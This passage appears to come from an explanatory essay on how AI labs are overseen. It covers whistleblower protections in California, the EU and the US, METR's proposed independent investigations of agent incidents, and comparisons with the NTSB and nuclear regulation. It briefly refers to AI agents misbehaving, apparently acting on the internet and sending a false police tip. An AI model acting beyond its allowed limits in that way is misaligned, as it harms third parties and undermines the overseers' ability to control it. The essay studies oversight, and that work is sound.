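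The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents on the internet might not qualify, although California's general law protects people who report something illegal. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A false tip to the Philadelphia police falls far below that threshold, and the people who inspected the first burned O-ring would not have seen it, on its own, as coming close either.

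SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the law itself, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That comes close to protecting reports of normalized deviance, because the standard is the company's own. The company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

No equivalent federal law covers AI safety as such. Existing statutes protect people who report particular offenses, such as securities fraud, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

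The European Union's rules protect more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. As in California, an employer who dismisses a whistleblower must show that the report was not the reason. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so someone who reports only a hunch still has little protection.

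### Outsiders with access

Employees can report only what they have noticed, and the labs' own accounts of their failures are selective. After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that AI companies log every serious case of misbehavior by their agents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough work, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see which part had caused the behavior. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

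OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research a much narrower task, covering one week of the agents' behavior. An accident investigator working under the same terms could have explained how Challenger's O-ring failed but not what happened on the teleconference.

Outsiders can still correct a company's account of itself. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's risk report of the previous August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR see internal data and publish this unwelcome conclusion, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That danger is real, and no safety investigator can publish everything. But readers must then trust METR's judgment, as NASA's top officials had to trust a readiness chart.

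METR's access also depends on the labs' consent, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board can legally require companies such as Boeing to provide documents and testimony. The board can't order anyone to act on its findings, which may make it easier for people to accept that it is neutral.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the law should place evaluators inside AI labs and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Inspectors can also gradually come to side with the people they inspect, since they share a building and often a profession. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them to another site after a few years to prevent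 this.

That did not prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the commission's staff suspected cracks in parts of the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect required absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, and that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.
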